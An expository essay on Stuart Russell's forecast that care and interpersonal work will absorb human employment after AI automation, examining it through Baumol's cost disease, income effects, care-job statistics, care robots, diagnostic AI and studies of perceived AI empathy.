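# Care work as the refuge for human employment after AI automation

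## What Stuart Russell forecast

One forecast is that once machines can do most jobs, people will still find employment in care work such as childcare, nursing, teaching, therapy and coaching, either because they do it better than machines or because customers want a person to do it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, set out a version of this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book mainly about keeping advanced AI under human control. For the forecast to come true, spending has to move towards these services, people have to keep providing them, and somebody has to pay those people enough to live on. Russell writes a lot about the second condition, less about the third, and very little about the first.

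### Care and interpersonal services

The care economy is the paid and unpaid work of looking after people's health, upbringing, learning and daily needs. It includes the work of nurses, surgeons, nursery staff, schoolteachers and home carers, as well as that of a daughter who bathes her elderly father unpaid. Russell's category is interpersonal services, which one person provides to another. He lists psychotherapists, executive coaches, tutors, counsellors, companions, and people who look after children and the elderly.

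Most of these jobs are both interpersonal services and care work, but the two categories don't fully overlap. An executive coach provides an interpersonal service but not care in the ordinary sense. Surgeons are part of the care economy, but Russell treats surgery as technical work and has more recently imagined a robot learning it in seven seconds. Growth in health spending alone would therefore not confirm his forecast, because much of that money could go to machines.

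Russell dislikes the phrase "caring professions" because it casts the person receiving care as dependent and helpless. He has in mind the wider work of helping people with what the economist John Maynard Keynes called "the art of life itself". That could include inspiring somebody to enjoy music, gardening or video games, as well as helping them out of bed.

### The argument of "Eliminating Work as We Know It"

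Russell makes the forecast near the end of a section in a chapter on misuses of AI. He begins the section by saying he is not qualified in economics, then takes up an old dispute. When a machine takes over a task, employment in that task falls immediately, but economists disagree about whether "compensation effects" elsewhere eventually make up for the loss.

Russell uses house-painting as an example, with a wider brush representing more automation. If the brush is one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years and almost nobody employs painters. With a ten-centimetre brush, most homeowners can afford to have their house painted, and thousands of painters find work. Rollers and spray guns, equivalent to a brush about a metre wide, lower the price further, but demand starts to level off and the number of painters begins to fall. Once one person can manage a hundred painting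 robots, very few painters are left. Employment therefore rises and then falls as productivity grows, a pattern whose mathematics Russell credits to the economist James Bessen. In the long run, he expects most industries to be far into the decline.

Russell also considers whether automation creates jobs that compensate for those it removes. He argues that making painting robots cannot employ as many people as painting did, because the robots would then cost more than the painters. But when painting is cheaper, people paint their houses a bit more often, and they spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs in other sectors. He reports that attempts to measure these effects have been inconclusive and doesn't pursue the question. This is unfortunate, because a shift of employment towards care depends heavily on how customers spend their savings.

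A standard economic explanation for such a shift is the Baumol effect, the tendency of services whose productivity lags to become more expensive relative to everything else. Russell does not invoke it, and William Baumol's name does not appear in the section, its notes or the index. For support, Russell cites the economist Richard Baldwin, whose book *The Globotics Upheaval* also predicts a future of personal services.

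Russell thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within a few decades machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people. Wages would then fall below the poverty line for anyone unable to compete for the remaining skilled jobs. He compares these workers to horses, which mechanical transport replaced once it cost less than their upkeep. Retraining everyone as data scientists would not solve the problem, because the world might need only five or ten million of them, while about a billion jobs are at risk.

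Part of this premise is now coming true quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index covers work that a freelancer can deliver remotely, so it does not show whether AI can lift a patient or mind a toddler.

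Russell allows that future generations may wonder why anybody worried about work at all. In case attitudes are slow to change, he considers what would follow if most people were better off with something useful to do while machines produced the great majority of goods and services. He concludes, "Inevitably, most people will be engaged in supplying interpersonal services". The word "inevitably" applies only under those conditions. Russell argues by elimination that if nearly everyone had a job, most of the jobs would have to be in these services. This leaves open whether there would be enough jobs or enough customers.

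### Why the work might stay human

Russell says in a single phrase that only humans can provide some services and that people would rather get others from humans. These two reasons need separate treatment because better machines threaten the first much more directly than the second.

Russell's first claim is that people have what he calls a comparative advantage in interpersonal relationships, because they can tell from their own experience how another person feels and will react. Nearly everyone knows what it is like to hit a thumb with a hammer or to suffer unrequited love. In *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, a McKinsey Global Institute interview about the book, Russell adds the example of someone writing a joke, who can check whether it is funny by noticing whether it amuses them. A machine can only learn from examples what separates jokes from other text.

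James Manyika, then chairman of the institute and the interviewer, objected that machines could mimic empathy, and that some people think automated systems might even show it better. Russell conceded that machines can simulate empathy, but replied that part of what he values is that "you actually care, not that you appear to care". This shifts the argument from what machines can do to what people prefer. A machine could be the more soothing companion and still lack what Russell wants from one. But his argument holds only to the extent that other people share his preference, which experiments on machine empathy have since begun to test.

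Russell himself recognizes that people are easily fooled by appearances, especially human ones. In *Human Compatible*, he worries about babies looked after by machines that seem to care for them as their parents do, but in fact do not. If customers cannot tell imitated caring from real caring, their preference for the real kind may not protect carers' jobs.

This is presumably why Russell pairs his prediction with a recommendation. He states the prediction most plainly in another interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, where his "guess" is that "most of us will" provide person-to-person services of some kind. But he told Manyika that we "may even want to reserve" interpersonal relationships for humans, and in the book he advises thinking twice before letting machines into these roles. He reasons that if being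 human is our main selling point, making imitation humans seems a bad idea. These roles would need reserving only if machines could enter them, so the forecast depends in part on a choice that societies have yet to make. Russell does not say what rule or law would put that choice into effect.

### The case against living on a basic income

The obvious alternative is for people to stop working and live on a universal basic income, a payment to every adult regardless of circumstances. In the book, Russell writes that some see this as paradise and others as "an admission of failure", and that the truth lies in between, depending on one's view of human psychology. Keynes had distinguished people who strive from people who simply enjoy things, and basic income is based on the assumption that the great majority are the second kind. Russell doubts that striving and enjoyment can be separated so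 neatly, because lasting fulfilment usually involves trying to achieve something against obstacles, as in climbing Everest rather than reaching the top by helicopter.

In the getAbstract interview, Russell himself endorses the harsher view that giving people a life of leisure on a basic income would amount to saying that humans have no useful function.

However, climbing Everest has a purpose, yet nobody needs to employ the climber. Russell came closer to filling this gap between purpose and employment in a December 2025 podcast interview, The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*. He said that hobbies and entertainment are "purely selfish", whereas people work partly to feel that they benefit others. His example was the English hospice movement, where people find it deeply rewarding to keep the dying company. The example supports his point about purpose well, but the hospice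 workers he described are largely volunteers, so it is poor evidence that the same need will produce paid jobs.

### Russell's explanation of low pay

Carers' low pay is a problem for the idea that most people will become carers. Russell's general rule is that high income and standing usually come from adding a lot of value to other people's lives. Childcare brings little income or standing, partly because "we don't really know how to do it". Parents will pay a bored teenager five dollars an hour and let them eat from the fridge, but nobody would hire an orthopaedic surgeon on those terms. Surgeons rely on centuries of research and years of training, and Russell stresses that the training works.

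Russell's figures vary. Speaking to getAbstract, he compared $6 an hour for childcare with $125 for someone to fix the car. Speaking to the McKinsey Global Institute, he compared $6 with $6,000 for a surgeon. These figures are illustrations rather than wage statistics. They also compare a casual babysitter with a fully trained professional, which makes the gap look wider than it would for a qualified nursery teacher.

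Russell's remedy is to learn how to improve human happiness, as medicine learned how to mend broken bones. Basic research into how minds work, both cognitively and emotionally, would inform training programmes and recognised qualifications for new kinds of practitioner, such as "life architects" who help people plan the overall shape of their lives. He expects this to take decades and admits that it starts from a low base, since experts still argue over how to teach children to read. He warns that without this effort, society risks an unsustainable degree of dislocation. His forecast of a good life in interpersonal work therefore also depends on research that, in his view, has barely begun.

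Russell's own example of a well-paid interpersonal job, executive coaching, does not fit this explanation well. He said on the World Economic Forum's podcast, soon after giving the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, that executive coaches earn relatively good money because they serve very rich people and corporations. This attributes their pay to their customers' wealth rather than to any science of coaching. What customers can afford may also explain babysitters' pay, since it mostly comes out of ordinary wages, and rival accounts of low care pay start from similar considerations.

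A second worry is that knowledge that can be written down and taught to people can probably be taught to machines too. In *If We Succeed*, an essay on the consequences of general-purpose AI, Russell (2022) lists teaching children to read among the things such systems could do for everyone. In 2019 he had used reading as his example of how little anybody knows about improving another person's life, and had included tutors in his list of interpersonal professions. The research that is supposed to raise tutors' pay could just as well be used to build software that replaces them, unless families insist on a human teacher.

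### Has the forecast changed?

Russell still expects human employment to shift toward care work, as he did in 2019. But he now expects machines to take over more of the work, and he sounds less confident that the shift will lead to a functioning economy.

In the book, Russell expected machines to take over "routine" labour. By the third Reith Lecture, he expected general-purpose AI to reduce employment in virtually all sectors, according to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a short summary on a socialist website. He knew of no near-term remedy for the resulting inequality except redistribution, so his objection to basic income is evidently not an objection to redistribution itself. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, he imagined a technology that made a twin of every person on Earth, more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing.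 He thought nobody would keep their job, unless there are areas that people choose not to automate or where humans are intrinsically better. He still expected "more and more people" to move into interpersonal professions, a weaker claim than "most", and he pointed out that someone who has driven trucks for 25 years does not easily become a carer for old people.

In the 2022 essay, Russell also expects finite resources such as land and human attention to become relatively more expensive as AI makes other things abundant. This single sentence is the closest he comes to discussing the Baumol effect. A higher price for attention would help those who sell it, but he does not estimate how many people could make a living that way.

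Russell sounded more pessimistic by December 2025, when he said on The Diary Of A CEO that governments, having once talked of retraining everyone as data scientists, were suddenly "staring, you know, 80% unemployment in the face". News reports presented this as a firmer claim. Kanchwala (2025), in *Massive Job Cut Claim*, reported him as saying that AI could eventually automate up to about 80% of existing jobs, which is different from 80% unemployment because people who lose one job may find another. In the interview, Russell used the number to describe a prospect that governments are failing to plan for, and he gave no date or calculation for it.

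In the same conversation he said that interpersonal roles would be "much, much more important" and that he would steer his own children towards them. He could imagine life coaching expanding dramatically. But he also said that he had asked hundreds of economists, AI researchers and science fiction writers to describe a world they would want for their children in which AI does all human work, and that none had managed it. He evidently does not count his own 2019 sketch as a full answer. The jobs he expected to vanish were those in which employers hire people by the hundred and simply replace those who quit, which also describes a fair amount of care work today.

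Top management has since joined the list of work at risk. A 2026 Handelsblatt interview with Russell is headlined *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* ("It is time to get rid of the CEO"). If he is right about that, executive coaches, the best-paid of his interpersonal professions, could also lose work because their clients are executives.

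## Why spending and jobs could shift towards care

The usual reason for expecting spending to shift towards care is the Baumol effect, also called cost disease. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen identified it in 1966 in a study of the performing arts (Gray 2018, *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*).

The standard example is a string quartet. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven piece now as they did in his lifetime, while a textile worker produces many times more cloth in an hour. Musicians' pay has still risen, because few people would train as cellists for the wages of 1800 when other jobs pay modern wages. Higher ticket prices or larger donations have to cover the increase.

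Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model of the whole economy. He divided it into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps rising, and a stagnant one, where it rises only occasionally. He argued that an activity's sector depends on whether labour is a means of making the product or is itself the product. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how much labour went into it, but parents judge a school partly by its class sizes. Baumol also put hospitals and police in the stagnant sector, though he accepted that the difference between the sectors is one of degree.

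### How care becomes dearer

Let L₁ be the number of people working in care and L₂ the number working in everything else. Each carer looks after the same number of people every year, so care output is a·L₁, where a is a constant. Output elsewhere is b·e^(rt)·L₂, so output per worker there starts at b and grows at rate r over time t. Baumol assumes that both sectors pay the same wage, because workers can change jobs, and that this wage rises in step with productivity outside care. The wage is therefore W·e^(rt), where W is its starting level.

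Dividing the wage by output per worker gives the cost of one unit:

- Care: W·e^(rt) / a
- Everything else: W·e^(rt) / (b·e^(rt)) = W / b

The cost of care therefore grows at rate r, while the cost of everything else stays flat. If productivity elsewhere rises a hundredfold, an hour of care costs a hundred times as much relative to manufactured goods. But it still costs one hour's wages, so a worker can afford as much care as before and far more of everything else. This depends on the other sector continuing to hire, because competition for staff raises carers' pay.

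### What happens to jobs

Higher costs don't by themselves create jobs, because customers may buy less. Baumol worked out two cases. In one, people keep consuming care and other goods in the same ratio, perhaps because the government subsidises care. Since each worker elsewhere produces more and more, keeping the ratio fixed means moving workers into care:

L₁/L₂ = K·e^(rt)

Here K is the starting ratio of care jobs to other jobs. Over time, care's share of jobs approaches 100%, and economic growth slows towards zero because nearly everyone ends up working in the sector where productivity isn't growing. In Baumol's other case, people keep spending the same share of their money on care. As care becomes more expensive, they buy less of it relative to other goods, and the ratio of jobs stays the same.

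The elasticity of substitution, written σ, covers both cases and everything in between. It measures how readily buyers switch between two kinds of goods when their relative price changes. If care becomes 1% dearer relative to other goods, the amount of care people buy relative to other goods falls by σ percent. Putting the relative cost from Baumol's model into this rule gives:

L₁/L₂ = K·e^((1−σ)rt)

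Suppose care starts with 20% of jobs, so that K is 0.25, and productivity elsewhere rises a hundredfold.

| σ | Care's share of jobs | Care produced, compared with the start | Everything else produced, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 4.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.6 times | 36 times |
| 1 | 20% | the same | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 2% | about an eighth | 122 times |

Care's productivity is equally stagnant in all four rows. How reluctant people are to substitute other things for care determines whether it takes in most of the workforce or almost disappears. Even with fairly strong reluctance (σ = 0.8), care's share reaches only 39%. The speed of the shift depends on how fast r grows. A hundredfold rise takes about 230 years at 2% a year and 23 years at 20%.

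Baumol expected some services to keep their paying customers and others to lose them. He thought families would keep paying for higher education because so many good jobs require a degree. Grand houses with large staffs had already almost vanished, and he expected fine restaurants and handmade furniture to survive mainly as luxuries. He thought amateurs would take over other activities, and in care the amateur is usually a relative. A family that can't afford a nursery or a care home can do the work itself, so demand for paid care may be much more sensitive to price than the need for care is.

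### Tests on past data

William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on US industry data from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). Relative prices rose in stagnant industries, as Baumol predicted, and relative output fell. Outside manufacturing, employment tended to grow more slowly in industries with faster productivity growth. The fall in relative output suggests σ was above 0, and the movement of jobs suggests it was below 1. These results are encouraging for the forecast, but they are averages over many industries and don't isolate care.

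Later work makes that average harder to rely on. *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, a study of the US economy since the Second World War, found that the price and quantity of services relative to goods moved in the same direction. A single fixed σ can't produce this pattern, because it implies that buyers shift away from whatever becomes relatively more expensive. The study attributed most of the pattern to the variety of industries counted as services. An estimate that combines nursing with telecoms and all other services may therefore be a poor guide to nursing.

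Productivity in health care is also hard to measure, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review of the theory and evidence, examines at length. Much public health care has no market price, so statisticians struggle to estimate how much a hospital produces. If they count operations but miss that more patients survive them, some of the apparent stagnation is unrecorded improvement.

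### Richer customers and the relational sector

Productivity growth also makes people richer, and as they get richer they divide their spending differently. Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. If it is above 1 for care, care's share of spending can grow even when σ is 1. Suppose care starts at 20% of all spending, its income elasticity is 1.2, and real incomes rise tenfold. Spending on care then rises about sixteenfold, and its share of all spending rises to 32%. Wages are the only cost in Baumol's model, so care's share of jobs would also rise to 32%.

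In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas bases a forecast much like Russell's on this effect. Imas expects spending to move into a "relational sector" of goods and services that buyers value partly because a human is involved. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers, but also tailors, craft brewers and clergy. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying reason is that humans are naturally scarce. As AI makes other goods cheap, real incomes rise, and people spend the gain on things they want more of as they get richer. If the relational sector also stays hard to automate, the Baumol effect adds to the shift.

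Imas gives income the larger role, citing an estimate by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income accounts for over 75% of past shifts between sectors. Those shifts were from farming to manufacturing and then to services of every kind, so the estimate doesn't show that the next shift will favour care.

Imas uses household budgets as evidence closer to the relational sector. In the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. The gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Neither finding shows that households want those services because a human provides them.

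Imas has tried to test for that motive in experiments. Imas and Kristof Madarasz told some participants that a random subset of people would be unable to get a product. Those participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for it, even though they were anonymous and couldn't be showing off. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints and varied how much AI had supposedly contributed to them. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print, but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one.

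These results explain why someone might pay extra for a hand-painted picture. They are much weaker evidence about care, because people rarely want a nurse for the sake of having something others can't. Imas extends the argument to nurses and teachers, whose attention and warmth are part of the service. This is plausible, but wanting attention and warmth is a different motive from wanting what others lack, and neither experiment tested it.

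The economist Philip Trammell raised a broader objection in a comment beneath the essay. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet performers' share of spending is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to technology, which keeps adding new things to buy. Billionaires' purchases today are therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich, because other products will be available by then.

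Trammell doesn't dismiss the relational sector altogether. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls its goods "human-intrinsic" and says they make it premature to conclude that the owners of machines will out-earn all human workers. Imas concedes that labour's share of national income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He thinks craftsmen declined because most households were still too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt.

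I think Trammell's objection is stronger for entertainment than for care. A recording replaces most of what a concert offers, but no product yet replaces most of what a night nurse does. Spending on care has also grown over a century in which new consumer goods kept appearing. Still, a family whose income rose tenfold could spend almost all of the increase on things that don't exist yet.

Even if Imas is right about demand, the new jobs may differ from today's. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* jokes that people will get relational jobs through relationships, and calls this a return to a much older understanding of labour. Finding work this way fits a personal chef or a spiritual guide better than a hospital nurse, whose employer hires on qualifications.

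### When almost everything is automated

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's reasoning to AI. In their model the economy consists of many tasks, each done by capital if someone has automated it and by people if not. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so a shortage of any one of them holds back total output. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is:

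(β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) · k^ρ

Here β is the fraction of tasks automated, k is capital per worker, and ρ equals (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, but accumulating more capital lowers it because automated goods become so cheap that people spend less of their income on them.

Labour's share of income depends on whether capital per worker grows fast enough to offset automation. If σ is 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 90% multiplies the first term by 81, so capital per worker has to grow 81-fold for labour to keep its share. Aghion and his co-authors give an example in which a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year, and workers end up with about two-thirds of national income even as the fraction of tasks they do approaches zero. Care could be among the last human tasks, although the model doesn't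 specify which tasks those are.

Aghion and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows enough about how automation proceeds to predict which side wins. In their example, automation approaches completion but never reaches it. If machines did every task, β would be 1 and labour's share would be zero. This is the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can do all economically useful tasks more productively than people. Paid human work would then survive only where customers insisted on a human.

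### Care jobs today

Care is already one of the main sources of new jobs. Private health care and social assistance employed 23.9 million people in June 2026, about 15% of all nonfarm payroll jobs, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The category includes nurseries and home carers but not schools, and it counts a hospital's accountants as well as its nurses. The sector added about 51,000 jobs a month over the year to July 2026. Health care alone gained 22,000 in July, when total employment fell. In an earlier monthly report described by Quartz, health care and related care work accounted for 124,000 of just over 130,000 new jobs.

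The Bureau projects that the sector will add nearly two million jobs between 2024 and 2034. About 740,000 of them would be for home health and personal care aides, whose number would reach 5.1 million. This growth is substantial, but far too small to move most workers into care. Federal forecasters also expect health spending to rise from 18% of GDP in 2024 to 20.6% in 2034, though much of that money pays for drugs, equipment and buildings rather than staff.

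Almost all of this growth can be explained without AI. Andy Cates's *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (Haver Analytics, 2025) reports that since the end of 2023, health and social care jobs have grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan. It attributes this mainly to ageing populations and backlogs linked to long COVID. An older population needs more care even if productivity and prices don't change, so a rising number of carers is not in itself evidence of the Baumol effect.

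Public funding makes σ look low. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, pay for a large part of health care, and patients whose insurer covers the bill have little reason to cut back when prices rise. Their reluctance to substitute results partly from a decision by legislators to fund care, which they could reverse. Baumol allowed for this kind of subsidy in his fixed-ratio case.

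There is more reason to suspect that AI has weakened office work. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict (described in *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while the share across the wider economy barely changed.

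The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The totals also don't show that people are moving from offices into care, because the 4.4 million new jobs include every kind of work outside white-collar occupations. Nursing requires training and a licence, so a graduate who can't get a job at a bank can't immediately start work as a nurse.

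## Whether care would stay human

More spending on care creates jobs for people only if people do the caring. Russell said they might, either because machines can't do the work or because customers don't want them to. Customers' preference for people could outlast the limits of machines, but customers may give it up if machines become much better or cheaper.

Most care jobs combine tasks that machines do well with tasks they do badly. Chin (2026), in *'AI-resilient' job doesn't mean AI-free, say workers*, describes Radiana Ahmad, a healthcare assistant who visits elderly people at home in Singapore. Some have dementia and others are lonely. She checks blood pressure, dresses wounds, helps people shower and exercise, and sees that they manage their medicines. Ahmad uses ChatGPT to translate for people who speak other languages, but she isn't too worried about her job, because she thinks AI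 can't bathe people or notice when they are sad. She is right about bathing, but the evidence gives less support to her claim about sadness.

### Physical tasks

Robots are a long way from washing and dressing a frail person without human help. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites two results from Stanford's AI Index. On RLBench, a simulation of 18 short object-handling tasks, the leading system succeeded 89.4% of the time. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge used longer household activities, which require a robot to plan, move around and handle objects in sequence, and the leading team completed only 12.4% of them. Bathing someone is harder still, because the person may slip, be in pain or refuse to get in.

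The most ambitious care robots are still prototypes. AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, rolled a man onto his side in a demonstration that Reuters reported in February 2025. Carers do this many times a day to change nappies and prevent bedsores. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, expected such robots to be ready for care facilities around 2030 and to cost at least 10 million yen (about $67,000).

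Japanese nursing homes have used simpler machines for years, including sensors that monitor residents in bed and devices that help staff lift them. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) studied 860 homes using a 2017 survey. Homes that buy robots may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers estimated the effect of robots by using differences in how generously prefectures subsidised them. Robot adoption led homes to employ more carers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. It also lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses, which the researchers thought was consistent with a lighter workload. A follow-up that tracked homes over time, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), again found that employment and retention rose with robot use.

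These results suggest that robots in nursing homes don't always replace workers. But Japanese homes struggle to recruit, so a machine that reduces the strain on carers' backs can help to fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. A robot that could do a whole night shift alone might reduce the number of jobs, and no home in these studies had one.

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright explains why adoption of care robots has been slow. He observed a nursing home that tried out a lifting machine, a robotic seal and the humanoid Pepper, and found that they added to the carers' work. Staff had to fetch, set up, clean and supervise the machines, and they soon gave up on the lifting machine because it took too long. When Pepper led exercise sessions, a carer stood beside it copying its movements so that residents would join in.

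### Cognitive tasks

AI has advanced much further on the parts of care that consist of reasoning about information. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system works through a simulated case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. Several AI "doctors" each propose a diagnosis and then debate it, weighing the cost of each further test.

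On 304 of the hardest cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time when they could consult textbooks and search the internet, and 22% of the time without references. On cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists, but hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. 박 (2026) reports this objection from TechCrunch in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"). The gap between the system and a good specialist team is therefore probably smaller. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the study also didn't establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center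 in Boston.

Diagnosis is a large part of a doctor's work and a small part of a home aide's. For nurses, the cognitive tasks easiest to automate are more mundane than diagnosis. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She uses at least eight kinds of AI before morning. Software sets her shifts, summarises patients' charts and drafts orders, and she spends much of the night correcting its errors.

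Even when such software works well, its effect on jobs depends on the employer. Suppose paperwork takes a quarter of a nurse's shift and software takes over all of it. The hospital could then give patients a third more nursing time, or provide the same amount with a quarter fewer nurses. Patients may want a human nurse in either case, but the hospital decides how many to employ.

### What "low exposure" means

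Guides to AI-proof careers often rely on measures of "exposure" to AI, and care work tends to score low on them. Fortune (2025) reported that home health aides rank among the least exposed occupations. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which classifies 831 occupations as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure.

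The Bureau combined five existing measures. Three estimate how well AI's abilities match the work in each occupation, and two map actual use of the chatbots Claude and Copilot onto occupational tasks. The Bureau ranked the occupations on each measure, took the median rank for each kind of evidence, and grouped the occupations with a clustering algorithm. According to Nordqvist, the low-exposure group includes dental hygienists, firefighters and housekeeping cleaners. But exposure varies a good deal among health jobs. Redacción Médica's *Las 10 profesiones sanitarias más expuestas a la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) lists nutritionists and physiotherapists among the ten most exposed health occupations.

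"Low" means that an occupation's tasks match current AI less well than other occupations' tasks do, and that people have rarely used language models for them. It doesn't mean that the job is safe, and the Bureau warns that the categories don't forecast employment, wages or the replacement of workers. For example, TechInformed reports that the Bureau projects a 5% fall in customer service jobs by 2035 but growth of nearly 4% in web developer jobs, although both occupations are in the very high group.

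Most of the five measures cover only language models, which is their most important limitation for care work. They include very little about robots, so a low rating would not change if somebody built a machine that could bathe people. The three theoretical measures are also based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. The Bureau's newest forecast of 847,300 more jobs for home health and personal care aides by 2035 is based mainly on an ageing population and demand for care at home.

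### Emotional tasks

Machines already do well at providing comfort and understanding in written exchanges, though many people expect these to be the last things machines can provide. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences and compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from people, including trained crisis-line responders. Participants rated the AI's replies about 16% more compassionate on average and preferred them 68% of the time. The AI's replies still came out ahead when participants knew who had written each one.

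Research on medical questions has found similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft et al., 2025) pooled 13 comparisons and found that raters judged the chatbots more empathic than the professionals by 0.87 standard deviations, about two points on a ten-point scale. The comparisons used written text, and the raters were often not the patients.

Other experiments isolate what people think a human adds by keeping the words the same and changing only the supposed author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by AI. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed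 shared feeling and care, rather than understanding alone. Participants also rated the reply lower if they suspected the supposed human had used AI, which is a concern for therapists who draft messages with a chatbot.

These findings are compatible. People rate a reply lower when they know a machine wrote it, but the machine's reply can be good enough that they still prefer it to a human's. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found both effects in one experiment that varied the real author and the stated author separately. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, and an AI label reduced that feeling whoever had written the message. For care jobs, this means that people do prefer a human, but better machines can outweigh that preference.

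*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The effect was about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological treatment. Participants used the chatbot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

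The trial compared Therabot users with people on a waiting list who got no treatment, so it can't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. Clinicians also monitored the conversations and could step in. But many people with depression never see a therapist, and for them a waiting list is a realistic comparison. If chatbots mostly reach these people, they could treat a great many patients while taking few clients from human therapists.

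We can learn little from the trial or the text experiments about depending on another person for years. Someone who reads a single kind reply can't find out whether its author will remember them next month. A home aide may notice, without being asked, that a client has stopped eating, and may have to persuade a frightened man with dementia to wash. Over several years, people could come to value a machine's endless patience more, or to find its sympathy hollow. Researchers would need to follow people who live with each kind of carer to find out.

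### Susskind's limits to automation

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what work would remain for people after AGI, when ability would no longer protect any job. One of his answers is a set of "preference limits", tasks that people would want a human to do even if a machine could do them better. He gives three kinds of reason for such a preference:

- Aesthetic reasons: people value the fact that a human made something, such as the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel or a hand-tailored suit.
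- Achievement reasons: people enjoy watching other people push their limits. Chess has flourished since computers surpassed the best players, because spectators care who is playing.
- Empathy reasons: people want another being to share what they feel.

Only empathy has much to do with care, and Susskind divides it into cognitive empathy, which means understanding what someone feels, and affective empathy, which means feeling it too. Machines have made great progress in understanding feelings but, in his view, none in sharing them, which would require consciousness. A dying woman who wants good pain relief may not care who provides it, but if she wants someone to share what she feels, a machine that feels nothing can't do that.

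Other writers are divided in the same way. Downes, who writes about education and technology, defines empathy as reading a person's values and feelings and reflecting them back, and concludes that machines easily outperform people at it. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* calls the same ability mimicry, because chatbots can't enter into another person's inner life. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that many recipients care about this difference, since labeling a reply as human mattered most when the reply claimed to share a feeling. But their participants were reacting to a label, which also supports Russell's worry that imitated caring easily fools people.

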